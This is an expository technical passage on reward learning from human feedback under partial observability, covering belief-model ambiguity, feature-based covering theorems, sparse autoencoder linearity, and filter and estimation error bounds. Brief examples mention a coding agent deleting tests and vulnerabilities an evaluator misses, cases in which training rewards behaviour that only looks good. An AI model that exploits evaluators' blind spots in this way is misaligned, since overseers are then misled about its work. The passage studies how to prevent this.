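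The learner values each success at 0.875 and each failure at 0.125. Its error on a whole run is therefore at most 20 · 0.125 = 2.5, and the general argument limits the regret to 5. The Euclidean length of the same error is about 570. Even a perfect bound on this length would be useless for limiting the regret, which can't exceed 20 anyway. A useful theorem for long runs would have to bound the largest error on any single trajectory directly.

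The actual regret in this example is zero. Every inferred return equals 2.5 plus 0.75 times the true return, so the learner ranks all policies correctly.

Because returns are restricted to im Γ, s need not fall as runs get longer. Here returns are sums of rewards on states, so s stays at 0.6 however many tasks there are. If the return could be any function of the run, s would fall to 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, with 20 tasks. The hardest return to recover would be one that depends on whether the number of successes is even or odd, since a single misreported task reverses it. No reward on success and failure states can produce such a return.

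### What happens when ambiguity remains?

If the ambiguity is not zero, then s = 0 and X does not exist, so none of these bounds applies. All of the feedback-compatible returns can then be close to fitting the ratings, and a tiny error in the assumed beliefs can determine which one the learner picks. So even if a learner with almost correct beliefs infers something close to one of these returns, that may not be good enough.

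The earlier example with options a, b and c and observations x, y and z shows how much this can cost. There the true rewards of 3, 0 and 0 produce the same ratings as rewards of 1, −2 and 4, and an evaluator who sees z considers all three options equally likely. Suppose the learner has the correct beliefs for x and y, but assumes these probabilities after z:

a: 1/3 − 2t, b: 1/3 + t, c: 1/3 + t

for some small positive t. With these beliefs, the ambiguity disappears from the learner's model, and exactly one set of rewards fits all the ratings. It is 1, −2 and 4. For z, for example, the terms with t add up to t(−2 · 1 − 2 + 4) = 0, and the rest gives the correct rating of 1.

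The learner therefore chooses c instead of a and loses 3. This happens whether t is a hundredth or a billionth, so making the assumed beliefs more accurate does not reduce the regret. The fit does not reveal the problem either, because the learner finds a unique solution that reproduces the feedback perfectly.

A developer who knew the size of the error could still notice the danger. In this example ρ is about 2.4t and s_Δ is at most about 1.2t, so the condition ρ < s_Δ fails for every t. The bound that a developer can calculate therefore gives no false assurance.

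## Can the learner do without an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs?

The belief matrix B, even an approximate one, assigns probabilities to complete runs, and nobody holds such beliefs. A person who reads a coding agent's report may suspect that the agent deleted some tests, but has no opinion about each of the thousands of command sequences that could have led to that report. Lang and Forré therefore describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features. They also show that a learner can recover the exact return with a model that differs from the evaluator's own, provided that the model is rich enough to reproduce the evaluator's judgements and the feedback is informative enough to determine everything the model leaves open.

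### Beliefs about features

A feature-based belief model has four parts:

1. a list of features, such as "the program runs" or "the story is funny"
2. a vector λ(ξ), which gives the features that trajectory ξ really has
3. a vector μ(ω), which gives the features that the evaluator believes the run has after seeing the observations ω
4. a set V of possible value vectors v, each of which gives one number per feature

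A feature can be a count or a degree as well as a yes-or-no property, for which the belief is a probability. The return and the evaluator's rating both multiply each feature by its value and add up the results:

G(ξ) = v · λ(ξ) and F(ω) = v · μ(ω)

The evaluator thus applies the right values to possibly wrong beliefs. We can stack the vectors λ(ξ) into a matrix Λ and the vectors μ(ω) into a matrix M, so that G = Λv and F = Mv. The set V must be a linear space, which means that sums and scalar multiples of its members are also in V.

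The belief matrix is the special case in which each trajectory has its own feature, equal to 1 for that trajectory and 0 for all others. Then Λ is the identity matrix, M is B, and V is im Γ.

A model smaller than B can give the same returns and ratings. Let the features be the discounted numbers of visits to each state, and let v be the reward function. Then Λ = Γ and M = B·Γ, so M has one column per state, while B has one per trajectory. The return depends only on the discounted visit counts, so the evaluator needs only their expected values.

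Values may also depend on combinations of features. If a frightening scene is welcome in a funny story but not in a sad one, the model needs another feature for stories that are both frightening and funny. The evaluator then needs a belief about that combination, which cannot be calculated from their separate probabilities that the story is frightening and that it is funny. A model with a feature for every combination can be as unwieldy as the belief matrix.

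### Which values can the ratings reveal?

Proposition 2.7 of Lang and Forré extends the earlier ambiguity theorem to features. A return function G̃ that the model can represent leads to the same ratings as G if and only if

G̃ = G + Λv′, where v′ is in V and Mv′ = 0

With G̃ = Λṽ and v′ = ṽ − v, the ratings agree exactly when Mv′ = 0. The ambiguity is therefore Λ(ker M ∩ V), which becomes ker B ∩ im Γ in the special case.

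A change in values that affects no rating is harmless if it also affects no return. Suppose every story with a dragon also has a knight, and the evaluator always believes that both are present or that neither is. The ratings then determine only the sum of the two values, which is all the return depends on. A model is complete if every undetectable change is harmless in this way, so that the ambiguity contains only zero.

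By Theorem 2.11, it is enough that the believed features span the true ones. This means that for every trajectory ξ there are weights Z(ξ, ω), which may be negative, such that

λ(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, ω) μ(ω), where the sum runs over the observation sequences ω

Multiplying both sides by v gives

G(ξ) = Σ Z(ξ, ω) F(ω)

The learner can therefore calculate each return as a weighted sum of ratings, without first finding v. If V contains every value vector, the condition is also necessary. When some λ(ξ) lies outside the span, there is a v′ whose inner product is zero with every μ(ω) but nonzero with λ(ξ). Adding v′ to v changes the return of ξ but leaves every rating the same, so the ratings cannot determine that return.

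These results start from the evaluator's ratings, and Lang and Forré cover choices in an appendix. Choices leave a constant unknown, but a reference run can determine it if everyone agrees on that run's features and return.

### A children's story

Lang and Forré illustrate completeness with an evaluator of children's stories. The learner recovers values of −2, 2, 1 and −1 for four features, and it recovers the same values in an adapted version where the evaluator only skims each story. The learner knows what the evaluator believes about four stories and finds the ratings from comparisons with a blank page, worth 0.

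| Story | Frightening | Happy ending | Funny | Long-winded | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four middle columns form the matrix M. The only difference between stories B and C is that the evaluator is less sure of a happy ending in C, so half the value of a happy ending is 3 − 2 = 1, and the full value is 2. The rating of B then gives a value of 3 − 2 = 1 for being funny, and the rating of D gives 0 − 1 = −1 for being long-winded. The value x of being frightening satisfies 0.5x + 2 = 1, so x = −2.

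Now suppose the full texts differ from what the evaluator believes. A and B both contain a frightening scene, which the evaluator only half suspected in A and missed in B. C does end happily. The true returns of the four stories are then 0, 1, 3 and 0. Standard training would prefer B, the story with the highest rating, even though its return is 2 lower than C's. A learner with the recovered values prefers C.

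The weights Z give the same answer. B's true features are 2 times A's believed features, minus 3 times B's believed features, plus 4 times C's believed features, so B's return is 2 · 1 − 3 · 3 + 4 · 2 = 1.

The four features describe 16 kinds of story, and the learner can now score all of them, including kinds the evaluator never read. If each kind had its own unrelated return, the learner would need at least 15 ratings besides the blank page. It needs fewer ratings here because of the assumption that the values of the features add up.

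### A vulnerability that the evaluator never suspects

The believed features fail to span the true ones if the evaluator never thinks of a feature that matters. Lang and Forré's example is code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does not detect.

Suppose a working program is worth 3 and a vulnerability subtracts 10. The evaluator sees two working programs, one of which has a vulnerability, suspects nothing and rates both at 3. The column of M for vulnerabilities contains only zeros. The learner may be able to identify the vulnerable program, but the ratings provide no evidence about whether the evaluator would mind the vulnerability. If the learner chooses the values of smallest magnitude that fit the ratings, as many fitting procedures do, it will treat the vulnerability as harmless.

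One more example corrects the model. The evaluator looks at a third working program and thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a vulnerability. The evaluator therefore rates it 3 + 0.5 · (−10) = −2, from which the learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10. The learner can then correctly value the second program at −7, although the evaluator still rates it at 3.

The evaluator's suspicion of the third program would be just as informative if it were wrong, because the rating depends on what the evaluator believes. So a developer who wants a complete model should look for examples that make the evaluator think about each important feature, which may be much easier than training people to detect every instance of it. However, the learner must know that the evaluator is suspicious and be able to recognise the real vulnerabilities.

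### How can a different model give the right return?

So far the learner has used the evaluator's own features and exact beliefs about them. Suppose it instead has another model, with features λ̂ and μ̂, matrices Λ̂ and M̂, and a set V̂ of possible values. Lang and Forré say that this model covers the true one if for every v in V there is some v̂ in V̂ with

Λ̂v̂ = Λv and M̂v̂ = Mv

Whatever the evaluator values, some setting of the learner's model gives both the right return and the right ratings, and the learner does not need to know which setting it is.

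Theorem 3.2 states that if the learner's model is complete and covers the true one, then every ŵ in V̂ that reproduces the evaluator's ratings also gives the true return. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let v be the evaluator's true values. Because the learner's model covers the true one, some v̂ in V̂ satisfies Λ̂v̂ = G and M̂v̂ = F.
2. The learner finds some ŵ with M̂ŵ = F. Hence M̂(ŵ − v̂) = 0, so the ratings cannot reveal the difference between ŵ and v̂.
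3. Because the learner's model is complete, this difference does not affect the return. Therefore Λ̂ŵ = Λ̂v̂ = G.

The theorem does not help when the feedback lacks the necessary information, because a complete model can cover the evaluator's true model only if the true model is also complete. To see this, suppose Mv = 0. The matching v̂ then satisfies M̂v̂ = 0. Since the covering model is complete, Λ̂v̂ = 0, and so Λv = 0. In the coding example, no complete model could have covered the evaluator before the third program appeared.

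Covering also allows no errors in a model without extra features. Suppose the learner's features are the trajectories themselves and it assumes a belief matrix B̂. To give the right return, v̂ must equal G. To give the right ratings as well, B̂·G must equal B·G for every possible G, so the learner must know exactly how B acts on im Γ. The learner can be less certain about the evaluator only if its model has extra features that make up for the uncertainty.

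### An evaluator of unknown reliability

The earlier example of an evaluator who reads reports of success and failure shows how extra features can do this. The evaluator gives the reported outcome a probability of 0.8, but the learner allows for either 0.8 or 0.9. The learner can give each outcome two features, one for each possibility. The features of the outcomes and the believed features after each report are then as follows.

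| | Success (0.8) | Failure (0.8) | Success (0.9) | Failure (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True failure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Report of success | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Report of failure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An evaluator who uses 0.8 corresponds to a v̂ whose last two entries are zero, and one who uses 0.9 corresponds to a v̂ whose first two entries are zero. Because v̂ can combine these two possibilities in any proportion, including negative ones, the model also covers an evaluator who uses any other probability.

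With only the two reports, the model is not complete. The ratings of 0.8 and 0.2 fit returns of 1 and 0, but they also fit returns of 0.875 and 0.125, as before. Now let the evaluator watch one success directly and rate it at 1. In the table, the two rows for reports add up to the sum of the rows for success and failure, so the learner can calculate the return of a failure as

0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0

This works whatever probability the evaluator uses, so with one inspected run the learner doesn't need to know how much the evaluator trusts the reports. At 0.55, where small errors in the assumed probability had large effects, the calculation gives 0.55 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.

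The learner still assumes that the evaluator trusts both kinds of report equally. If the evaluator gives the reported outcome a probability of 0.8 after a report of success but 0.9 after a report of failure, the ratings are 0.8 and 0.1, and the learner infers a return of −0.1 for a failure. The model would need more features to cover this evaluator. It would then need more feedback to stay complete, such as a rating of a failure that the evaluator watches directly.

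### Translating between two sets of features

Checking the definition of covering directly would require a matching v̂ for every v. Theorem 3.5 gives a simpler sufficient condition, which is that a single linear map Ψ translates the learner's features into the evaluator's:

λ(ξ) = Ψλ̂(ξ) for every ξ, and μ(ω) = Ψμ̂(ω) for every ω

If V̂ contains Ψᵀv for every v in V, the learner's model covers the true one. The proof moves Ψ from the features to the values:

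v · λ(ξ) = v · Ψλ̂(ξ) = (Ψᵀv) · λ̂(ξ)

The same calculation with μ in place of λ shows that the ratings agree too, so v̂ = Ψᵀv works. The learner doesn't have to find Ψ, but the same Ψ must exactly satisfy both the equation for what happened and the equation for what the evaluator believes happened.

Suppose an evaluator assigns a value of −4 to each vase that a robot breaks. The learner's model counts broken vases on the left and right separately. Ψ adds the two counts, so Ψᵀv assigns −4 per vase to each count. The learner can represent the evaluator's values without knowing that the evaluator ignores the distinction between left and right.

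Symmetric features, which Lang and Forré use in one example, can help make such a model complete. If the camera shows only the left side and the evaluator never suspects damage on the right, the ratings give no information about vases on the right. The evaluator's model is complete, since it involves only one unknown value, but the learner's model is not. If the learner assumes that both sides have the same value, V̂ contains only vectors of the form (x, x). A rating of −4 for a single broken vase on the left then determines both values.

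This assumption helps, but it is also risky. If the vase on the right is an heirloom worth −10 to the evaluator, the restricted model no longer covers the evaluator. But it still fits every rating perfectly, and the robot learns to treat the heirloom like any other vase.

### Richer models need more feedback

Enlarging V̂ preserves covering, because every v̂ that worked before is still available. But it can destroy completeness by adding changes to the return that do not affect the ratings. Lang and Forré discuss this trade-off in an appendix. In the extreme, a model that allows any return to go with any ratings covers every evaluator, but nothing about the return can be inferred from the ratings.

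As before, the learner needs at least as many independent ratings as there are independent ways its returns can vary. But even a million ratings can fail if the evaluator's beliefs never vary in some direction that matters, as with the vulnerability.

The two requirements also differ in how a developer can check them. Completeness depends only on the learner's model, so the developer can test it by calculating ranks, as with the belief matrix. Covering is a claim about the evaluator. If no ŵ in V̂ can reproduce the ratings, covering fails, at least if the ratings contain no noise. But a perfect fit does not prove that covering holds, as in the heirloom example. A developer could start with a rich model, restrict it only where there is reason to believe the restriction, and then collect feedback aimed at the remaining ambiguity.

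### Could a foundation model supply the features?

Writing down features by hand seems hopeless for open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré make what they call a preliminary proposal to take them from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. While such a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which encode information about the text. In terms of the theory, the procedure has four steps:

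1. The network reads the full record of a run, and its activations serve as λ̂(ξ).
2. A copy, adapted to mimic the evaluator's beliefs, reads what the evaluator saw. Its activations serve as μ̂(ω).
3. The learner finds one weight per activation so that the weighted sum of μ̂(ω) predicts the evaluator's feedback.
4. It applies the same weights to λ̂(ξ) and trains the policy on the resulting return.

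A standard reward model would use the same activations for prediction and training, as if the evaluator had understood everything represented in the network. Here, the separate copy of the network accounts for the evaluator's mistakes. If an evaluator overlooks a bug in a program, the copy should represent the program as correct, while the original network should represent it as faulty.

The proposal needs a network that models the run better than the evaluator does, because λ̂ has to contain the features the evaluator missed. It also needs the two copies to encode features in the same way. If adaptation changes which direction in the activations represents a bug, weights the learner found on one copy will not carry over to the other, and no single Ψ will satisfy both equations.

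### How linear are the features in neural networks?

Lang and Forré's case for covering depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) traces the idea to early word models such as Word2Vec and GloVe. In those models, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" roughly equals the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen".

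Much of the recent work on the hypothesis uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. According to *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025), their design assumes that activations are linear combinations of features and that there are more features than activations, an assumption called superposition.

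Superposition is a problem for Theorem 3.5 because the theorem needs features to be a linear function of activations, whereas under the superposition hypothesis activations are built out of features. Suppose a network stores three features in two activations, as arrows of length 1 at angles of 120° to each other. The arrows add up to zero, so the values any linear formula gives them must also add up to zero. No weights on the two activations can therefore represent an evaluator who gives the features values of −2, 2 and 1, because those values add up to 1.

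An SAE can sometimes avoid this because it isn't linear. A simple encoder could measure how far the activation vector points along each of the three arrows and set negative values to zero. It would then recover any single feature exactly, but when two features are present at once, its output for each is half the correct strength. A learner that used these outputs would undervalue combinations even if it had the right value for each feature alone.

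Sparse coding, an older method, searches for the best combination of features separately for each input, and in this example it would find both at full strength. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that an SAE replaces this search with a single pass and may therefore return a worse code. The paper's definition of the linear hypothesis requires only approximate equality between the activations and the combination of features, while Theorem 3.5 requires exact equality.

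SAEs may fragment concepts, as the title of the 2026 paper on visual concepts suggests, but this need not prevent covering. If an SAE splits one concept into several features, Ψ can add them up again, as it did with the vases. Completeness becomes harder to achieve, however, because the evaluator's beliefs must vary enough to determine a value for each fragment.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) is more worrying. It argues that SAEs and linear probes (which read a concept off the activations with a weighted sum) both fail at compositional generalisation. A policy in training may well produce familiar features in new combinations, and Ψ has to work for those too. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that whole sets of SAE features are unstable. If two runs that are alike in everything the evaluator cares about activate different sets, a fixed Ψ works only if it translates both sets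 into the same evaluator features.

In the proposal's favour, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* attributes the alignment between representations to linear structure, and Ψ is itself a linear map from one set of concepts to another. But Ψ has to map to a person's concepts, and agreement among learned representations is only indirect evidence about those.

Work on SAEs also mostly concerns the first half of the proposal, whether λ̂ contains the right features. The linear hypothesis gives no reason to expect that an adapted copy will hold the evaluator's beliefs, which μ̂ requires. The evidence suggests that approximate covering is plausible for some features, but that exact covering is unlikely.

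### What if the model only nearly covers the evaluator?

Theorem 3.2 does not apply to a model that gets the true return or the ratings even slightly wrong, and Lang and Forré leave approximate covering to future work. However, the weights in their completeness theorem lead to a short bound.

Suppose the learner's believed features span its true ones, with weights Ẑ(ξ, ω). For the evaluator's true values, suppose that some v̂ in V̂ gives every return to within δ and every rating to within τ. Let m be the largest gap between the evaluator's ratings and those that the learner's fitted ŵ predicts. Finally, let κ be the largest sum of |Ẑ(ξ, ω)| over ω for any trajectory ξ. Then for every trajectory,

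|inferred return − true return| ≤ δ + κ(τ + m)

The proof compares ŵ with v̂. ŵ predicts the evaluator's ratings to within m, and v̂ predicts them to within τ, so their predictions differ by at most τ + m. The learner's returns are weighted sums of its predicted ratings, so the returns under ŵ and v̂ differ by at most κ(τ + m). The return under v̂ is within δ of the true return. If the covering is exact and the fit is perfect, then δ, τ and m are all zero and the bound reduces to Theorem 3.2.

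By the usual argument, the regret is at most 2(δ + κ(τ + m)). Unlike the earlier norm bounds, this one limits the error on each trajectory, so it does not grow just because there are more trajectories. In the earlier example with 20 tasks, the learner assumes 0.9 instead of 0.8. Suppose the features are the numbers of successes and failures. The learner calculates the return of 20 successes as 1.125 times the rating of 20 reported successes minus 0.125 times the rating of 20 reported failures, so κ = 1.25. With the true values, its model would rate 20 reported successes at 18 instead of 16, so τ = 2. Both δ and m are zero. The error bound is therefore 1.25 · 2 = 2.5, which is exactly the learner's largest error. The Euclidean length of the same error was about 570.

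The bound also shows how accurate a translation between features must be. If Ψ gives each of the evaluator's features, true and believed, to within t, then δ and τ are at most t times the sum of the absolute values in v. In the story example that sum is 6. The largest sum of absolute weights for any of the four stories is 9, from the weights of 2, −3 and 4 for story B. If the learner's model has the same κ and fits the ratings perfectly, the error in each return is at most 6t + 9 · 6t = 60t. The best story is worth 2 more than the next, so the guarantee that the learner picks it requires 60t to be below 1, which rules out an error of two percentage points in each feature.

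Related results also trace how errors in other kinds of beliefs affect the outcome. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) bounds the effect on the return when evaluators misjudge what the agent can do. For example, an evaluator may do better to prefer a slower route if the trained agent would make mistakes on the faster one. Zolnouri and Cayci trace how errors in an estimated model of the environment affect the learner's own beliefs, and through them the features and the reward.

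A developer can calculate κ from the learner's model and measure m on the feedback, but δ and τ depend on the evaluator. The developer could estimate τ by giving evaluators a fixed scoring rule, such as points for each feature of a story, and asking them to judge runs by that rule instead of their own values. The developer would then know v and could compare the evaluators' ratings with those the adapted network predicts. This test could reveal errors in the assumed beliefs that ordinary feedback would not, but only for the features in the rule and the kinds of run in the test.

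## What can be guaranteed when beliefs and rewards are estimated from limited data?

The results so far assumed unlimited comparisons, and most also assumed that the learner had a complete record of every run. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the learned reward when comparisons are limited and, as in their chatbot example, the learner never sees the state. Their bound separates the error that more comparisons would remove from the error caused by wrong beliefs about the hidden state. It holds only if the hidden state changes quickly and the evaluator's beliefs are correct. The bound is informative only when the estimated beliefs are very accurate, more accurate than any in the paper's reward experiment.

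### From messages to a reward

The learner works in four stages:

1. It estimates a model of the hidden process from recorded runs. The model consists of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and observation probabilities Φ(o | s).
2. It filters with this model, which gives a belief b_t about the hidden state at each step.
3. It describes each run by features. Every action in every state has a known feature vector φ(s, a). The learner averages this vector over its belief and adds up the averages along the run.
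4. It looks for the weights ṽ that best predict the evaluator's choices from these features.

The true reward is v · φ(s, a) for some unknown weights v. Such linear rewards are common in the theory, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses one as its example.

Errors at each stage carry over to the next. Suppose a poor model leads the learner to assign a probability of 0.4 to a user having been frustrated, when the correct probability is 0.2. If frustration is the only feature, the learner attributes each bad rating to twice as much frustration as it should, so it infers half the true weight for frustration.

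### When does a filter recover from its mistakes?

Each update of the filter has two steps. The learner predicts the next state using P, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Prediction tends to bring two different beliefs closer together, because random changes in the state make its past matter less. The correction can push them apart. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give an example in which two beliefs about three states start 0.15 apart and are 0.186 apart on average after one observation. (The distance here is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.)

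Whether the first effect outweighs the second depends on how much certain distributions overlap. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no outcome in common. Two numbers, called Dobrushin coefficients, describe the model:

- κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action.
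- κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states.

Suppose a user is either calm or frustrated and has a 60% chance of being in the same mood at the next message. The two next-state distributions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so κ_P = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the user's words match the mood 75% of the time, κ_Φ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

Zolnouri and Cayci require that

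α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here α = 0.2 · 2.5 = 0.5. If the user's mood instead has a 75% chance of staying the same, κ_P falls to 0.5, α rises to 1.25, and the guarantee no longer holds.

If κ_Φ = 1, every state produces the same observations, so they carry no information about the state. This value also minimizes α, and so makes the condition easiest to meet, because a learner that gets nothing from its observations cannot misread them.

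The condition also excludes many hidden states that matter to a chatbot's developer, because those states persist. Suppose a user has one of two goals and keeps the same goal from one message to the next with 95% probability. Then κ_P = 0.1, and α is below 1 only if κ_Φ is above 0.963, which means that the user's messages point to the right goal less than 52% of the time.

A filter can also be stable because informative observations keep correcting it. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) proves that the effect of the initial belief shrinks exponentially fast if the process is observable, which roughly means that clearly different beliefs about the state lead to clearly different predictions of the next observation. Under the same assumption, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) approximates the full belief with one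 computed from only the most recent actions and observations. This kind of stability suits persistent goals better. But these stability theorems compare beliefs computed with the same model, whereas a learner with an estimated model adds a new error at every step.

### How accurate are the learner's beliefs?

Let δ_P be the largest distance between the learned and the true next-state distribution for any state and action, and let δ_Φ be the same for observations. Let b⋆_t be the belief that the true model would give after the same actions and observations. Theorem 4.1 of Zolnouri and Cayci then bounds the average distance between b_t and b⋆_t by

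(1 − α^t)/(1 − α) · (2δ_Φ + (3 − 2κ_Φ)δ_P)

The bound is stated for log-linear models, in which the logarithm of each probability is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of known features. It is stated in terms of the error in those weights, and the form above follows from the proof. The average is over observations from the true process, and the learner must know the correct initial distribution. An extension to very wide neural networks adds an error that shrinks as the networks get wider.

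In the first example, with α = 0.5, suppose δ_P and δ_Φ are both 0.01. Each step adds at most 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 of error. At most half of the existing error carries over to the next step, so the total stays below 0.04/(1 − 0.5) = 0.08, however long the run is.

The proof splits the new belief error into three parts, which come from the wrong observation model, the wrong transition model and the previous belief error. McDonald and Yüksel had already handled the third part for a filter with the correct model and a wrong starting belief. They need only the weaker condition

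α′ = (1 − κ_P)(2 − κ_Φ) < 1

Zolnouri and Cayci say they need the stronger condition because each step adds new errors. But the weaker condition is enough if we reorder the steps of the proof. Let p⋆ be the true prediction of the next state and p the learner's prediction, before either is corrected using the observation.

1. Correct p⋆ with the true observation model and with the learned one. The results differ by at most 2δ_Φ on average.
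2. Correct both p⋆ and p with the learned observation model. If observations followed that model, McDonald and Yüksel's lemma would bound the average distance between the results by (2 − κ_Φ) times the distance between p⋆ and p. They follow the true model instead, which adds at most δ_Φ.
3. The distance between p⋆ and p is at most (1 − κ_P) times the previous belief error, plus δ_P.

Together, these steps show that, on average, the new belief error is at most α′ times the old one, plus 3δ_Φ + (2 − κ_Φ)δ_P. The table compares the two arguments when δ_P = δ_Φ = 0.01. Its third row is a four-state example from Zolnouri and Cayci.

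| Hidden state | κ_P | κ_Φ | α | Belief error, Theorem 4.1 | α′ | Belief error, reordered proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, 60% chance of staying | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Mood, 75% chance of staying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | No bound | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Four-state example | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Goal, 95% chance of staying | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | No bound | 1.35 | No bound |

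Zolnouri and Cayci also tested the filter in simulation, on models with 20 hidden states, 10 actions and 20 observations. They changed each model slightly and ran the original and changed filters on the same 25-step histories. As the theorem predicts, the belief error rose and then levelled off, and it was roughly proportional to the change in the model. The error was larger in models with a higher α.

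### Estimating the hidden process

To make δ_P and δ_Φ small, the learner must estimate how hidden states behave without observing them. Zolnouri and Cayci analyse a version of expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for such problems. In each round, the learner uses its current model to infer which hidden states probably occurred, then adjusts the model to make those states and the observations more likely. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the amount of data. The proof requires a starting guess close to the true model and observations that contain enough information to identify the parameters.

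The tests used five models with 25 states, 15 actions and 25 observations, chosen because they passed numerical checks of the theorem's conditions. The learner started from a good guess and had 80,000 runs of 200 steps each, or 16 million observed steps, plus 25,000 runs for scaling its adjustments. After 20 rounds, its median error was 0.42 of the initial value and levelling off. A reference version that approximates unlimited data reached 0.29.

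### From beliefs to weights

The learner describes each comparison of two T-step runs by the difference between their feature totals. Suppose the belief error, averaged over the steps of a run, is at most ε_b, and feature vectors have length at most B_r. Then the learner's description of a comparison is off by at most 4·T·B_r·ε_b.

The weights have length at most r_v, so two runs can differ in return by at most D = 2·T·B_r·r_v. Among the weights that satisfy this limit, the learner picks those that make the N observed choices most likely. Theorem 6.9 bounds the resulting error, with high probability, by the sum of three terms:

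- a statistical term, which up to logarithmic factors is proportional to √(d/N)/ρ, where d is the number of features
- a belief term, 8·T·B_r·ε_b·(1 + D/4)/(ρ√ζ)
- a regularisation term, 2·r_v·√ζ

The number ρ describes how much information a choice carries, and ζ is a positive constant that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons leave some weights undetermined. The theorem measures the error by

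√( average of (learned − true return difference)² + ζ · ‖ṽ − v‖² )

The average runs over the comparisons in the training data, and both return differences use the learner's features.

The proof uses the curvature of the loss that the learner minimises, which is at least ρ in the directions that the data cover. The learner's weights can therefore be far from the true ones only if the loss has a steep slope at the true weights. This slope comes partly from the evaluator's random choices, whose contribution shrinks as 1/√N, and partly from the wrong features, whose contribution remains however many comparisons there are.

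Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ roughly proportional to the belief error ε_b, which makes both the belief term and the regularisation term scale as √ε_b. More comparisons shrink only the statistical term, so halving the other two requires reducing the belief error to a quarter of its value.

The square root appears because the proof allows for comparisons that give no information about some direction of the weights. If the comparisons vary enough in every direction (a form of data coverage), the same proof works with ζ = 0, and the belief term is proportional to ε_b itself.

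### Why long runs need so many comparisons

The curvature constant is

ρ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D))

Here ρ is the slope of the sigmoid at D, the largest possible difference in return. If T·B_r·r_v = 1, then D = 2 and ρ is about 0.105. If runs are five times as long, then T·B_r·r_v = 5, D = 10 and ρ is about 0.000045. When two runs differ in return by 10, the evaluator picks the better one 99.995% of the time, so it is hard to tell from the choices whether the difference is 10 or 12. The number of comparisons needed for a given statistical error grows as 1/ρ², so making the runs five times as long increases it by a factor of about five million.

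This calculation treats every comparison as the most lopsided one possible. If most pairs of runs are close in value, the choices between them carry far more information than ρ indicates.

Researchers have studied the same problem for learners that see the state. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that earlier bounds for a family of exploring algorithms scale exponentially with the maximum reward, which makes them vacuous even for moderately large rewards. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this exponential factor by exploring differently, though some researchers had conjectured that the factor was unavoidable. The algorithm requires a learner that can choose what the evaluator compares, whereas Zolnouri and Cayci work with a fixed dataset.

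Other recent bounds limit the total regret over many rounds of learning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves such a bound for an algorithm that uses randomised exploration and learns from comparisons of whole trajectories. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), the algorithm follows its current best estimate. The bound on its total regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but it also has a factor that grows exponentially in η, which sets how strongly the policy pursues reward rather than staying close to a reference policy.

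### When is the bound informative?

Zolnouri and Cayci tested Theorem 6.9 with 20 states, 5 actions, 5 features and runs of 10 steps. They set B_r = 0.1 and r_v = 1, so D = 2. They gave the learner features with a chosen belief error between 0.05 and 0.3 instead of running a filter. The simulated evaluator's choices followed the correct features. They varied the number of comparisons from 10 to 50,000 and ran 100 trials per setting. The median error fell with more comparisons, generally rose with the belief error, and stayed below the theorem's bound throughout.

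That last result is weak evidence for the theorem, because any learned weights would have satisfied the bound. At a belief error of 0.05, the belief term is about 6.1 and the regularisation term about 1.9, so the bound is about 8.0 before the statistical term is added. But the true and learned weights both have length at most 1, so they can be at most 4.4 apart in the theorem's measure. The bound exceeds this maximum at the other belief errors too. In this setting, it becomes informative only when the belief error is below about 0.013, even with unlimited comparisons.

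The measured error rises with ε_b partly because the constant ζ increases from 0.9 to 6.6 over the tested range, so the same mistake in the weights produces a larger measured error when the belief error is larger. Zolnouri and Cayci found the same broad pattern using Euclidean distance, but some of the curves cross.

A developer would also have to establish how large ε_b is. Theorem 4.1 bounds only the average belief error, while Theorem 6.9 uses a bound that holds for every run in the dataset at once. For the first mood example, with model errors of 0.01, runs of 10 steps, 10,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, this bound on ε_b is about 10, although a belief error can never exceed 1. About 8.6 of this does not depend on the model's accuracy, and that part grows slowly as comparisons are added. Longer runs would reduce it, but they also increase D unless the reward per step is small.

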